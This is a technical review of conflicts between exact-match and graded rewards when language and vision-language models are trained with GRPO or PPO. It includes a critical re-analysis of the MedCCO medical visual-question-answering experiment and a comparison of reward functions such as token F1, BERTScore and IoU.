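# Conflicts between exact-match and graded rewards in reinforcement learning of language and vision-language models

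## Two kinds of reward and how they train a model

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a program or a second model gives the answer a numerical score, called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. Developers use this method widely on large language models and on vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Some training questions have an answer that a program can check, such as a multiple-choice letter or a number. Others ask for free text, which can be partly right and so needs a graded score. Many teams want one model that handles both, so they put both kinds of question into one training run. Some researchers report that this improves one kind of task at the expense of the other, while others have mixed the two with little or no loss. How rewards change a model helps explain why these reports could both be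 true.

### Two questions about one scan

*A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images* (Lau, Gayen and colleagues, 2018) contains questions that clinical trainees wrote about 315 radiology images, with about ten questions per image. Two of its examples, "Are the lesions ring-enhancing?" and "How would you describe the abnormalities?", concern the same finding. (A ring-enhancing lesion has a rim that shows up brightly after an injection of contrast dye.) Suppose the reference answer to the first question is "yes" and the reference answer to the second is "multiple ring-enhancing lesions".

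The yes/no question is a closed question, meaning that a short reference settles whether an answer is correct. *Improving Medical Reasoning with Curriculum-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Rui, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the medical study that reported a conflict between the two kinds of task, uses an exact-match reward for such questions, which is 1 if the answer equals the reference and 0 otherwise. If the reference is "yes", the answer "yes" earns 1, while "no" and "probably" both earn 0.

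For the description they use a graded reward, which can take many values:

R = ½ λ (BLEU-1 + ROUGE-1) + (1 − λ) BERTScore, with λ = 0.7

Roughly, BLEU-1 is the share of the response's words that occur in the reference, and ROUGE-1 is the share of the reference's words that occur in the response. BERTScore compares embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words, so words with similar meanings count as close. In the response "several ring-enhancing lesions", two of the three words match the reference, so BLEU-1 and ROUGE-1 are both 0.67. Assuming a BERTScore of 0.95, the reward is 0.35 × (0.67 + 0.67) + 0.3 × 0.95, or about 0.75. An exact-match reward would be 0, even though few radiologists would mark the answer wrong.

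The problem is clearer with longer reference answers. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) gives an open question whose reference answer is "blind-ending loop of bowel arising from the cecum". A radiologist would probably recognise this as the appendix, but the response "dilated appendix" shares no words with the reference. Human markers also give partial credit. When Lau and colleagues marked answers by hand, they gave "right lung" half a point on a question that asked for the lobe, where the correct answer was "right upper lobe".

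Some graded rewards do not need a reference answer. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) train language models with two sources of reward. One is a verifier, a program or model that checks only whether the final answer is correct. The other is a reward model, trained on human preferences, that gives the whole response a numerical score without using a reference answer.

### From a score to a change in the model

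A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. Multiplying these along a response y to a prompt x gives the probability of the whole response, π(y|x). The model in this role is the policy. Training seeks the parameters θ that make the average reward as high as possible. Nobody can list all possible responses, so the training program samples a few and estimates the policy gradient from them:

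∇J(θ) = average over sampled y of [ R(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x) ]

The gradient ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the log-probability of y fastest. For each sampled response, training moves the parameters along this direction in proportion to the reward. Because the reward is only a multiplier, the scoring program does not need to be differentiable, so an exact-match test can serve as the reward just as a smooth similarity score can.

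Suppose a model with one parameter answers "yes" with probability 0.25 and "no" with probability 0.75, and raising the parameter makes "yes" more likely. In the standard logistic form, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the parameter is 0.75 for "yes" and −0.25 for "no". If "yes" earns a reward of 1 and "no" earns 0, the expected gradient is 0.25 × 1 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves the expected gradient unchanged, since 0.25 × 11 × 0.75 − 0.75 × 10 × 0.25 = 0.1875. But each sample now contributes either +8.25 or −2.5 instead of 0.75 or 0, so an estimate from a handful of samples is mostly noise.

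To reduce this variance, the algorithm subtracts a number b, called a baseline, from every reward before multiplying it by ∇ log π. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, explain why this does not change the expected gradient. The probabilities of all responses sum to one, so the average of ∇ log π is zero, and so is b times that average. The argument holds only if b is independent of the response whose reward it adjusts. In the toy case with rewards of 1 and 0, a baseline of 0.25 cuts the variance of a one-sample estimate from about 0.105 to 0.047. The reward minus the baseline is the simplest form of what the field calls the advantage (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025), the number that determines how strongly, and in which direction, an update changes a response's probability.

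### The GRPO advantage, worked once

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, gets its baseline from the samples themselves. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method, has the model write a group of G responses to the same prompt, and gives response i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model answers the yes/no question about the scan eight times and is correct twice. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25, so the correct answers are 0.75 above the mean and the wrong ones 0.25 below it. The average squared deviation is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the within-group spread, is 0.433. Each correct response therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. Every token of a response carries that response's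 advantage, so the whole chain of reasoning before a correct "yes" becomes more likely, including any mistaken steps.

Published numbers can differ from these because there are two conventions for the standard deviation. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) gives the version above, which divides the sum of squared deviations by G. Dividing by G − 1 instead gives +1.62 and −0.54 for the same group. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides by G − 1, so it reports ±0.7071 for a group of two, where dividing by G gives ±1.

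Dividing by the group's spread is called per-group normalisation, and it makes the unit of the reward irrelevant. If the two correct answers had earned 100 points each instead of 1, the advantages would have been the same. If all eight responses earn the same reward, they form a dead group, in which every numerator is zero and the prompt contributes no reward gradient. Some later variants subtract the group mean but skip the division. That mean includes the response's own reward, which seems to break the independence condition, but Han and Hu show that the only effect is to multiply the estimate by (G − 1)/G, or 7/8 for a group of eight, and a slightly larger step size makes up for this.

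Two further parts of the method limit how far the model moves. Clipping, which GRPO borrows from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), compares a token's current probability with its probability when the response was sampled. With the common limit of 0.2, if a token started at probability 0.30 in a response with a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.36 no longer improves the training objective. If the response has a negative advantage, lowering the probability below 0.24 no longer improves it. A separate penalty grows as the model drifts from a fixed reference copy.

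The formula does not depend on the kind of reward. Rui and colleagues describe GRPO as using rule-based rewards instead of reward models, and many teams now use it that way. In the original experiments, however, *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question and scored them with a reward model.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses a learned value function to compute its baseline. The value function is typically a second network about as large as the policy, and it predicts the eventual reward from the text written so far. Because this prediction replaces the group mean, PPO needs only one response per prompt, its advantage can vary from token to token, and the advantage is not divided by the spread of a group's rewards.

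### Across prompts or within one response

Teams combine exact-match and graded rewards in two quite different ways, and the literature often discusses them together.

When rewards are mixed across prompts, each prompt has one type of reward. *OneThinker* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains one vision-language model on many tasks this way. A multiple-choice or mathematics answer earns its reward if it is equivalent to the reference. A reward model rates how similar a free-text answer is to its reference, and the reward for locating an object is the overlap between the predicted box and the true one. GRPO compares scores only within a group of responses to the same prompt, so it never compares a 0.75 for a description with a 1 for a "yes". The two types of reward affect each other only when the optimiser averages the gradients of all prompts in a batch and updates the shared parameters.

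Mixing within one response means adding two or more scores for the same text before computing its advantage. Liu and colleagues study, among other tasks, a model that learns to call software tools. Its response earns 0 or 1 for correct format, plus between −3 and 3 for how well the calls match the reference calls. Here both scores enter the total that is compared within the group, so the size of each directly affects the advantage. Different combinations of scores can also give the same total. A total of 1 may come from a badly formatted response with a partly correct call, or from a well-formatted one whose call earned 0.

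Whether a team needs to adjust the relative scale of its rewards depends partly on the algorithm. Yin and colleagues score mathematics prompts with a verifier and conversation prompts with a reward model, and they divide the reward-model scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's scale. They use PPO, so this division changes the balance between the two tasks. Under GRPO with per-group normalisation, it would have cancelled out.

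Actual training runs are seldom pure cases. Rui and colleagues mix the two kinds of reward across prompts, but the reward for every response is 0.8 times its correctness or similarity score plus 0.2 times a score for correct format. Once all responses in a group follow the format, the format score adds the same 0.2 to each reward. Subtracting the group mean removes that 0.2, and the division that follows cancels the factor of 0.8. Until then, the format score is a second reward within each response, and the model gets part of its training signal from it.

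### Three meanings of "conflict"

A reward conflict is a drop in performance on one task caused by optimising another task's reward at the same time. This definition does not specify why performance drops, and authors use the word "conflict" for at least three possible causes: updates of unequal size, updates that point in opposing directions, and rewards that favour different behaviour. Each cause requires different evidence and probably a different remedy.

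Gradient size is the easiest to measure. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, trained language models with GRPO on mixtures of tasks, drew each task with equal probability, and tracked the squared length of each task's gradient. In a mixture of programming, number puzzles, mathematics and financial questions, the squared length for programming reached 15 times that for mathematics. In a mixture of three mathematics datasets, basic arithmetic reached 33 times the others. Its gradient was therefore about 5.7 times as long (the square root of 33), as if arithmetic had a learning rate, the factor that sets how far each update moves the parameters, 5.7 times higher. Arithmetic also improved least in the second half of training. All of these tasks had checkable answers, so gradient sizes can differ greatly even when no task uses a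 graded reward.

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two gradients as conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative, meaning that they point more than 90 degrees apart. As *Recon* (2023) shows, a small step for one task changes the other task's loss in proportion to minus the inner product of the two gradients, so the other task's loss rises when the angle exceeds 90 degrees. The lengths of the gradients affect only the size of the change.

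The table uses made-up two-dimensional gradients to show how gradient size and direction together affect each task's reward. The optimiser takes the average of the two gradients as its step. The last two columns give the resulting change in each task's reward per unit of step size, for small steps.

| Closed-task gradient | Free-text gradient | Cosine | Change, closed task | Change, free-text task |
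|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | +53 | +3.5 |
| (10, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | +50 | +0.5 |
| (10, 0) | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | +47 | −2.5 |
| (1, 0) | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

In the top three rows, the closed task's gradient is ten times as long as the free-text task's. When the two gradients roughly agree, the free-text task gains more than the 0.5 it would have gained alone in the batch with the same weight of one half. When they are at right angles, it gains exactly 0.5. It gets worse only when the gradients oppose each other, so a difference in length alone does not put the tasks in conflict. In the bottom row, the gradients are opposed and equal in length, but both tasks still improve.

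Yu and colleagues similarly conclude that conflicting gradients are harmful only in combination with a large difference in length and high curvature. High curvature means that the gradient changes quickly along the step, which makes the small-step calculation unreliable. A difference in gradient size can also harm a task indirectly, even when the gradients don't conflict. If one task's updates are so large that training becomes unstable, the engineer lowers the learning rate for everything, and the task with small gradients then learns too slowly. In such a run, the free-text task ends up worse than it could have been, but the closed task has not undone anything it learned.

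The geometry of opposing gradients is more settled than how much they explain in practice. Yu and colleagues removed the opposing component from each gradient and reported an absolute improvement of more than 30% on multi-task reinforcement learning problems. But *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted conflicting pairs of gradients throughout training and found that their frequency did not correlate well with performance. Both works predate GRPO. A negative cosine between two gradients is a reason to look further, but it is weak evidence of harm unless performance on the task also drops.

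Two rewards can favour different ways of answering, and this kind of conflict is the hardest to detect from gradients. A verifier gives the same reward of 1 to a bare "yes" and to a "yes" after a page of careful explanation, while a reward model may score the explanation far higher. A word-overlap score against a five-word reference falls with every unnecessary word. Rescaling the updates doesn't remove this disagreement, because the rewards use different criteria for a good answer.

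How much harm that disagreement does depends on how the two rewards are mixed. When each prompt uses only one of them, the model can in principle learn to answer a yes/no question with one word and another prompt with a description, because the prompt usually makes clear which is expected. It may still fail if a habit learned on one kind of prompt spreads to the other. When both rewards score the same response, that response cannot be both short and long, so the model can only learn whatever compromise gives the highest sum.

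## The medical imaging experiment that reported a conflict

In May 2025, Rui and colleagues released MedCCO, a vision-language model that answers questions about medical images. They trained one version on closed and open questions together, and another on closed questions first, then open ones. The second version scored higher, which they attributed to a conflict between the two kinds of reward. The difference was about two percentage points at most, and their experiment does not rule out several other explanations.

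### The two training runs

The experiment started from the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an openly available family of vision-language models from Alibaba. The training data comprised 14,379 closed and 12,996 open questions from three public datasets, VQA-RAD (radiology images), SLAKE (X-ray, CT and MRI images) and PathVQA (mostly pathology images). Roughly three quarters of the closed questions came from PathVQA.

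The model generated ten responses to each prompt. The exact-match reward scored answers to closed questions, and the blend of word overlap and BERTScore scored answers to open ones. Joint training mixed both kinds of question in the same batches. Staged training, which Rui and colleagues call a curriculum, used all the closed questions before any open ones. The closed questions were meant to teach the model to reason about medical images, a skill it could then adapt to free-text answers.

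They tested the trained models on eight benchmarks. Three were in-domain, taken from the test portions of the training datasets. The other five were Quilt-VQA (pathology), PMC-VQA (a broad range of diseases and imaging methods), MedXpertQA (expert-level multiple choice), OmniMedVQA (questions built from 41 older imaging tasks) and the health and medicine part of MMMU, a general university-level test.

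### A gain of two points or less

The table gives average accuracy in percent. "Cleaned" means a larger model first reworded or removed open questions that did not fit their reference answers.

| Training | 3B, in-domain | 3B, out-of-domain | 7B, in-domain | 7B, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 47.5 | 68.1 | 48.5 |
| Run labelled simply "GRPO" | 73.7 | 49.0 | 77.5 | 49.0 |
| Joint, not cleaned | 73.4 | 48.3 | 73.6 | 51.8 |
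| Joint, cleaned | 75.9 | 51.4 | 77.5 | 53.0 |
| Staged, cleaned | 77.6 | 51.9 | 79.5 | 54.2 |

Only the last two rows compare staged with joint training on the same questions. Staging added 1.7 points in-domain and 0.5 out-of-domain for the 3B model, and 2.0 and 1.2 for the 7B model. The paper also reports larger gains, but they don't isolate the effect of staging. The gains of 11.4 and 5.7 points in its abstract are over the 7B model before any training. The discussion of the ablation (the set of runs that vary one ingredient at a time) credits the curriculum with 3.9 points in-domain at 3B and 5.2 out-of-domain at 7B, but those gains are over the run labelled "GRPO".

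Once the questions were clean, the jointly trained model beat the untrained one on all eight benchmarks at both model sizes, although on some by only a tenth of a point. If there was a conflict in these runs, it reduced the improvement but did not reverse it.

The averages give every benchmark equal weight, whether it has 150 questions or 11,000. The next table shows how many points staging gained or lost on each benchmark.

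| Benchmark | Closed test questions | Staged minus joint, 3B | Staged minus joint, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 272 | +3.2 | +4.2 |
| SLAKE | 416 | +1.2 | +3.7 |
| PathVQA | 3,659 | +0.6 | −1.9 |
| Quilt-VQA | 344 | −3.0 | +2.2 |
| PMC-VQA | 2,000 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,000 | +1.9 | +1.4 |
| OmniMedVQA | 11,124 | +1.6 | +2.2 |
| MMMU, health and medicine | 150 | +2.1 | +0.7 |

At 7B, the in-domain gain from staging comes entirely from the two small datasets. Staging produced about 11 more correct answers than joint training on VQA-RAD and 15 more on SLAKE, but about 70 fewer on PathVQA. If every question counted equally, joint training would lead in-domain at 7B, by about 83% to 82%, while staging would still lead at 3B by a little under one percentage point.

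Some of these differences could easily be due to chance. The 0.7-point difference on MMMU amounts to a single question. On Quilt-VQA, staging hurt the smaller model and helped the larger one, which suggests noise more than a systematic effect. Treating the two models' results as independent samples gives a standard error of about 1.6 points for the 2.0-point in-domain gain at 7B, and about 1.4 for the 1.2-point out-of-domain gain. These standard errors are somewhat too large, because both models answered the same questions. The best evidence for staging is from OmniMedVQA, where both model sizes improved by at least twice the standard error of about 0.6 points.

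None of this accounts for the variation between training runs. Two runs with identical settings but different random seeds produce different models, and Rui and colleagues report one score per setting. A later experiment gives some idea of how large this variation might be. In *GRASP*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short-answer questions drawn mostly from the same three datasets. Over three seeds, its accuracy on open questions had a standard deviation of 0.3 points in-domain and 0.2 out-of-domain. A two-point gap would be hard to dismiss if MedCCO's scores varied that little, but they probably vary more. Dong, Dong and colleagues trained only about 1% of the parameters, used a different method and pooled thousands of test questions, whereas a third of MedCCO's in-domain average comes from the 272 questions of VQA-RAD.

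As of January 2026, Rui and colleagues had posted only the original version of their paper, and Dong and colleagues still cited it as a preprint that October.

### Sharp and smooth gradients

Rui and colleagues attribute the gain to staging, which keeps closed and open questions out of the same batch. In their account, an exact-match reward can jump from 0 to 1 when the answer changes only slightly, so closed questions produce sharp gradient updates. The reward for open answers changes gradually, so its gradients are smoother and less sensitive. They argue that mixing the two kinds of question creates an imbalance that makes learning unstable. This explanation mainly concerns the size of updates, although in the same passage they also use the term "gradient conflict", which usually refers to the direction of updates.

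The problem with this account is that the reward is only a multiplier, so a sudden jump from 0 to 1 does not by itself make the gradient steeper. A jump could still matter by widening the spread of rewards in a group, but the advantage formula in the MedCCO paper divides by that spread. Suppose five of ten answers to a yes/no question are correct. With the format reward included, the correct ones earn 1.0 and the others 0.2. Now suppose five of ten descriptions have a similarity score of 0.7 and the other five 0.6, which earn 0.76 and 0.68. The first gap is ten times as wide as the second, but in both groups the better responses get an advantage of +1 and the worse ones −1.

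The training objective also contains a re-weighting coefficient, but it cannot correct a difference in gradient size between closed and open questions. For these data the coefficient is about 0.47, the same as the share of open questions in the training set. A weight of 0.47 on each closed question and 0.53 on each open one would give both kinds the same total weight, even though there are slightly more closed questions. The coefficient would still be 0.47 if the gradients from closed questions were ten times as large as those from open questions.

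Exact-match rewards could also produce the opposite imbalance, with open questions influencing a joint run more than closed ones. Dong and colleagues found that with such a reward, about four in five groups in the first epoch (the first pass through the data) were entirely right or entirely wrong, which made them dead groups for the correctness reward. Their data includes many short free-text questions that the model almost never gets right, so the share for yes/no and multiple-choice questions alone may well be lower. A similarity score, by contrast, seldom gives ten different descriptions exactly the same value, so nearly every open question produces some gradient.

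An imbalance is still possible because, as Wu and colleagues' measurements show, the length of a gradient depends on more than the advantages. Showing that the type of reward was responsible in MedCCO would require measuring the gradients from closed and open questions separately during the joint run and checking whether their sizes or directions changed along with performance. Rui and colleagues report no such measurements. Another medical paper, *MedXIAOHE* (2026), mentions gradient conflicts in simultaneous training and a collapse in the variety of responses in staged training, but only from preliminary experiments.

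### Open answers are missing from the comparison

If closed questions produce the stronger updates, joint training should hurt open answers most. The ablation cannot test this because it reports scores only for closed questions. Its scores for the staged 7B model on the three in-domain datasets (76.3, 79.4 and 82.8) match the closed-question scores in the paper's main results table, and its out-of-domain scores are also for closed questions. The two-point advantage of staging is therefore on closed questions, the type that should dominate joint training under the sharp-gradient account.

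MedCCO made some of its largest gains on the open answers in the main table. On the blended similarity score, it reached 40.0 on VQA-RAD, 65.7 on SLAKE and 29.6 on PathVQA, compared with 29.8, 40.2 and 27.8 for the run labelled "GRPO". But the jointly trained model does not appear in that table, so we can't tell from the published numbers whether it wrote descriptions as well as the staged model did or much worse.

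A conflict could also lower closed-question scores in other ways, for example by making training unstable or by carrying habits from descriptions into short answers. However, the staged model did all its final training on open questions and still ended with better average scores on closed ones, so optimising the graded reward evidently did not erase what it had learned from them. The paper suggests that the penalty for drifting too far from the reference copy may have helped.

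### Order, difficulty and reward type

Staging changed which rewards shared a batch, but it also moved training from easier to harder questions. Closed questions are usually easier, since a random guess is right about half the time on a yes/no question, and Rui and colleagues note that reinforcement learning was harder with open questions. This ordering might help even if every question used the same reward. A model that has already learned to recognise organs and imaging methods will more often write descriptions that partly match the reference, which gives the graded reward something useful to reinforce.

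The schedule also changed what the model practised last, and it filled each batch with a single kind of question. The published ablation lacks two runs that would have been useful. The first would have trained on open questions before closed ones, keeping the rewards apart while removing the progression from easy to hard. If that run had also beaten joint training, the case for a conflict between rewards would be stronger. The second would have ordered the closed questions alone from easy to hard, to show how much a curriculum gains without any change of reward.

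### Cleaning the open questions

The same ablation shows a larger effect than staging. Many open questions in these datasets have reference answers that include more than was requested. One question is "What is the main organ in the image?", but its reference answer is "Liver, Heart, Spleen, Lung". A model that correctly names the liver matches one reference word in four, so the ROUGE-1 part of its reward is 0.25. To score well, it would have to list additional organs. Another question is "What type of imaging is this?", and its reference answer, "MRI, Diffusion Weighted", gives both the method and the sequence.

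Rui and colleagues had the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL check the open questions without looking at the images. For each one, it predicted how an expert would answer, compared this with the reference answer, and kept, reworded or discarded the question. It reworded the question about the main organ as "Identify the main organs visible in the image." The original training sets list almost 13,800 open questions, so the checker probably discarded several hundred of them. Dong and colleagues had the same problem when they built their dataset, and dropped overly broad questions such as "What is present?"

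This cleaning raised the jointly trained 7B model's in-domain accuracy by 3.9 points, about twice the gain from staging. At 3B, it added 2.5 points in-domain and 3.1 out-of-domain, while staging added 1.7 and 0.5. The two gains were equal only in the 7B model's out-of-domain average, at 1.2 points. All of these results come from single runs.

This is also the paper's most direct evidence that one kind of question affects the other, because the checker changed only the open questions and the scores are for closed ones. On SLAKE, the untrained 7B model answered 71.6% of the closed questions correctly. Joint training with the original open questions lowered this to 67.8%, while joint training with the cleaned ones raised it to 75.7%. Both runs combined an exact-match reward with a graded one, so the mixture of reward types cannot explain the difference. More likely, poorly matched open questions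 made the graded reward misleading, and the damage spread to closed questions through the shared parameters.

Staging may have helped by keeping the remaining bad questions away from the model until it had learned the closed task. The ablation has no staged run on the uncleaned questions, so it doesn't test whether staging helps more when the open questions are worse.

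## Choosing a reward for each kind of answer

In MedCCO, rewording the open questions helped more than staging did, probably because the graded reward had been penalising correct answers. Changing the reward function can also fix some of these errors. The reward function determines which answers count as good and how many groups are dead because every response in them earns the same reward.

### The options and their scores

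| Reward | Possible scores | Typical scores within a group | Common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| String match | 0 or 1 | Often all 0 on free text | Rejects paraphrases |
| Symbolic maths check | 0 or 1 | All 0 on hard problems, all 1 on easy ones | Rejects answers it cannot parse |
| Multiple choice | 0 or 1 | Usually mixed, because guesses sometimes succeed | Rewards lucky guesses |
| Token F1 | 0 to 1 | A few distinct values, with many zeros | Credits wrong answers that share words with the reference |
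| ROUGE-1 | 0 to 1 | Similar to token F1 | Credits answers padded with extra words |
| BERTScore or embedding similarity | Up to 1 | Bunched near the top | Scores wrong answers almost as high as right ones |
| Box overlap | 0 to 1 | 0 for every miss, varied for hits | Treats near and distant misses alike |
| Judge model | 0 or 1, or a scale | Depends on the scale | Accepts some nonsense answers |
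| Reward model | Any number | Almost always all different | Rewards style as well as content |

A symbolic maths checker parses both answers as expressions and tests whether their difference simplifies to zero. It accepts 0.5 for 1/2 and x² + x for x(x + 1), both of which a string match would reject. Multiple choice avoids the problem of wording, but a model that guesses among four options will get about two answers right in a group of eight. GRPO reinforces those lucky guesses like any other correct answer.

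For boxes, the usual reward is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 10 units square and the predicted box is 5 units too far to the right, they share 50 of the 150 square units they cover, so the IoU is 0.33. At an error of 10 units the boxes no longer overlap, and the IoU is 0, the same as at an error of 100. A model that rarely hits the target therefore gets little guidance. *MedLoc-R1* (2026) addresses this problem for medical images with a reward schedule that adjusts the difficulty of the task to the model's performance.

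A reward model learns from pairs of responses that people have compared. In the usual formulation, the difference between two responses' scores gives the probability that a person would prefer the higher-scoring one, and a difference of 1 means 73%. Only differences affect this probability, so the scores have no natural zero and no fixed range.

A single training run can use several of these functions. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-R1*, trained vision-language models with four of them:

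- Yes/no and multiple-choice answers earn 1 if they match the reference.
- Numbers read from charts earn 1 if they are within 0.01 of the reference. Read as an absolute error, this is very strict for a revenue figure in dollars and very loose for a proportion such as 0.004.
- Boxes earn their IoU.
- Captions earn a similarity score based on word embeddings.

Before training, Xu, Li and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each candidate question eight times, and dropped every question whose eight responses all earned the same reward. This removes most groups with identical rewards at the start of training, although new ones appear as the model improves.

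They then added the question types one at a time to a 3B model's training and measured its average score on four benchmarks. The untrained model scored 46.3. Training on yes/no questions alone lowered this to 44.2, adding multiple choice raised it to 47.2, and adding charts raised it to 48.0. Adding boxes left the average unchanged, and adding captions raised it to 49.2. Mixing in two graded rewards did not visibly lower the average. But each step also added new training questions, so the gains cannot be attributed to the rewards themselves, and none of the four benchmarks tests captioning.

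### A correct paraphrase and a wrong finding

Suppose the reference answer to a question about a chest X-ray is "small left pleural effusion", meaning a little fluid between the left lung and the chest wall. The table shows the scores of four possible responses. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of BLEU-1 and ROUGE-1, the two word-overlap shares.

| Response | Correct? | Exact match | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-1 | Token F1 |
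|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small left pleural effusion | Yes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| minimal fluid around left lung | Yes | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| small left pleural nodule | No | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| no left pleural effusion | No | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Exact match gives the paraphrase the same score as the two wrong answers. Token F1 is worse because it ranks the paraphrase below both of them. If these four responses formed a group, their mean F1 would be 0.68, so GRPO would make the two wrong answers more likely and the correct paraphrase less likely.

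Embeddings help with the paraphrase because "fluid" and "effusion" have related meanings. But "effusion" and "nodule" also occur in similar sentences, as do "left" and "right", so their embeddings are often close. A fluent answer with the wrong finding can therefore score almost as high as a correct one.

Another limitation is that the caption reward in *Mixed-R1* ignores word order. For each token in the response, it finds the reference token with the most similar embedding, then averages these similarities. It does the same from the reference to the response and takes the mean of the two averages. The embeddings come from the model's input layer, where a word has the same embedding whatever its neighbours are, so reordering the words doesn't change the reward. If the reference is "a small nodule and a large effusion", the response "a large nodule and a small effusion" gets a perfect score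 of 1.

### Semantic scores that bunch together

In *Adaptive Reinforcement for Open-ended Medical Reasoning via Semantic-Guided Reward Collapse Mitigation*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) use "reward collapse" to mean that semantic scores are nearly the same for answers with different meanings. They say MedCCO's reward does not account for this problem. They trained their own system, ARMed, from the 3B version of Qwen2.5-VL on the same three medical datasets.

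They first recorded the scores that ordinary semantic rewards gave during training. BERTScore averaged 0.986 with a spread of 0.029, and the cosine similarity between sentence embeddings averaged 0.903 with a spread of 0.045. The paper calls these spreads variances, but they must be standard deviations, because a score between −1 and 1 with a mean of 0.986 cannot have a variance as high as 0.029.

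The test results suggest that the average BERTScore is high even when answers are poor. On PathVQA, the untrained model had a BLEU-1 of 5% and a BERTScore of 87%. Training with the ordinary semantic reward raised BLEU-1 to 52%, but BERTScore rose only 11 points, to 98%. Because BERTScore varies so little, adding it to a word-overlap score such as BLEU-1 has little influence on which response scores higher.

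ARMed stretches the semantic scores around a moving threshold T:

r̂ = (r − T) / (1 − T), limited to the range −1 to 1

r′ = ½ [1 + tanh(α r̂)]

Here r is the original score, r′ is the new one, and α sets how steep the curve is, with separate values above and below the threshold T. Suppose T is 0.98, and α is 5 above it and 2 below. A score of 0.99 becomes 0.99, while a score of 0.97 becomes 0.12, so a gap of 0.02 grows to 0.87. The training program records recent scores, leaves out very low ones, and moves T in small steps towards a chosen percentile of the rest, so the same answer gets a lower new score as the model improves.

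In training, the stretched scores had a spread of about 0.10 for BERTScore and 0.11 for cosine similarity. But stretching cannot correct a wrong ranking. If the nodule answer scores slightly higher than the correct paraphrase, the curve can greatly widen the gap.

Liu, Yang and colleagues also argue that the best policy stays the same because the mapping preserves the ranking of answers. That does not follow, because training maximises the average reward, and the mapping can change which model has the higher average. In the example above, a model that always scores 0.97 has a higher average before the mapping than one that scores 0.99 half the time and 0.94 the other half. After the mapping, the first averages 0.12 and the second about 0.51.

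The full ARMed system averaged 82.4 on the in-domain benchmarks, compared with 77.9 for GRPO with the ordinary semantic reward and 79.4 for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the reference answers. Out of domain, they scored 43.2, 42.0 and 41.1 respectively. However, ARMed also includes fine-tuning on worked medical reasoning, followed by a second round of reinforcement learning. In the ablation, replacing the ordinary semantic reward with the adaptive one raised the average by 0.2 points without the extra training and by 1.4 points with it.

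Even these small gains are hard to interpret. The scores for open answers are BLEU-1, ROUGE-1, BERTScore and cosine similarity, which also serve as rewards, so a model could improve on them without giving better medical answers. Without the extra training, replacing the ordinary reward with the adaptive one slightly lowered both semantic measures while word overlap rose. Multiple-choice accuracy is a more independent test. With the extra training, it rose by 0.7 points on PMC-VQA and 1.4 on MedXpertQA, or 14 and 27 more correct answers out of 2,000 on each, which could be chance.

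Xu, Li and colleagues found similar bunching when they compared five rewards for captions. One reward used ModernBERT, a language model whose token embeddings they averaged into one vector per response. This reward stayed very high throughout training, which they took as a sign that it could not distinguish between responses. The model trained with it averaged 43.7 on the four benchmarks, similar to the 43.3 to 43.9 reached with three of the other rewards. Their own token-matching reward led to an average of 44.7. The untrained model averages 43.9 when told to reason before answering, so four of the five rewards produced no improvement that bunching could have reduced.

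### Exact match against partial credit

Token F1 can train a better model than exact match, even though it gives credit to wrong answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-0.8B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Each training question required two to four linked facts. They compared exact match, token F1, and token F1 with a floor of 0.1 for well-formed answers that share no words with the reference. They ran each reward with three random seeds and kept everything else the same.

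The table gives exact-match accuracy in percent, averaged over seven benchmarks with 51,713 questions in total. Each figure is for the best checkpoint up to the given training step. The untrained model scored 9.2.

| Reward | Seed 42, step 180 | Seed 43, step 180 | Seed 44, step 180 | Seed 43, step 230 | Seed 44, step 312 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with floor | 32.2 | 29.2 | 30.8 | 31.3 | 30.9 |
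| F1 | 31.3 | 28.3 | 31.8 | 29.1 | 35.2 |
| Exact match | 30.1 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 26.4 | 31.8 |

Up to step 180, training on exact match gave the worst result at every seed, even though the table also scores answers by exact match. If the choice of reward made no difference, a reward picked in advance would have a 1/27 (about 4%) chance of coming last at all three seeds, and the chance that any of the three rewards would do so is 11%. Jayadas and colleagues also chose each checkpoint using the same questions on which they report its score, which inflates the results, perhaps unevenly. They consider only the 6.9-point gap between F1 and exact match at seed 44 clearly larger than this effect. By the end of the longer run, that gap had halved and exact match had overtaken F1 with the floor, so exact match may just be slower to improve at first.

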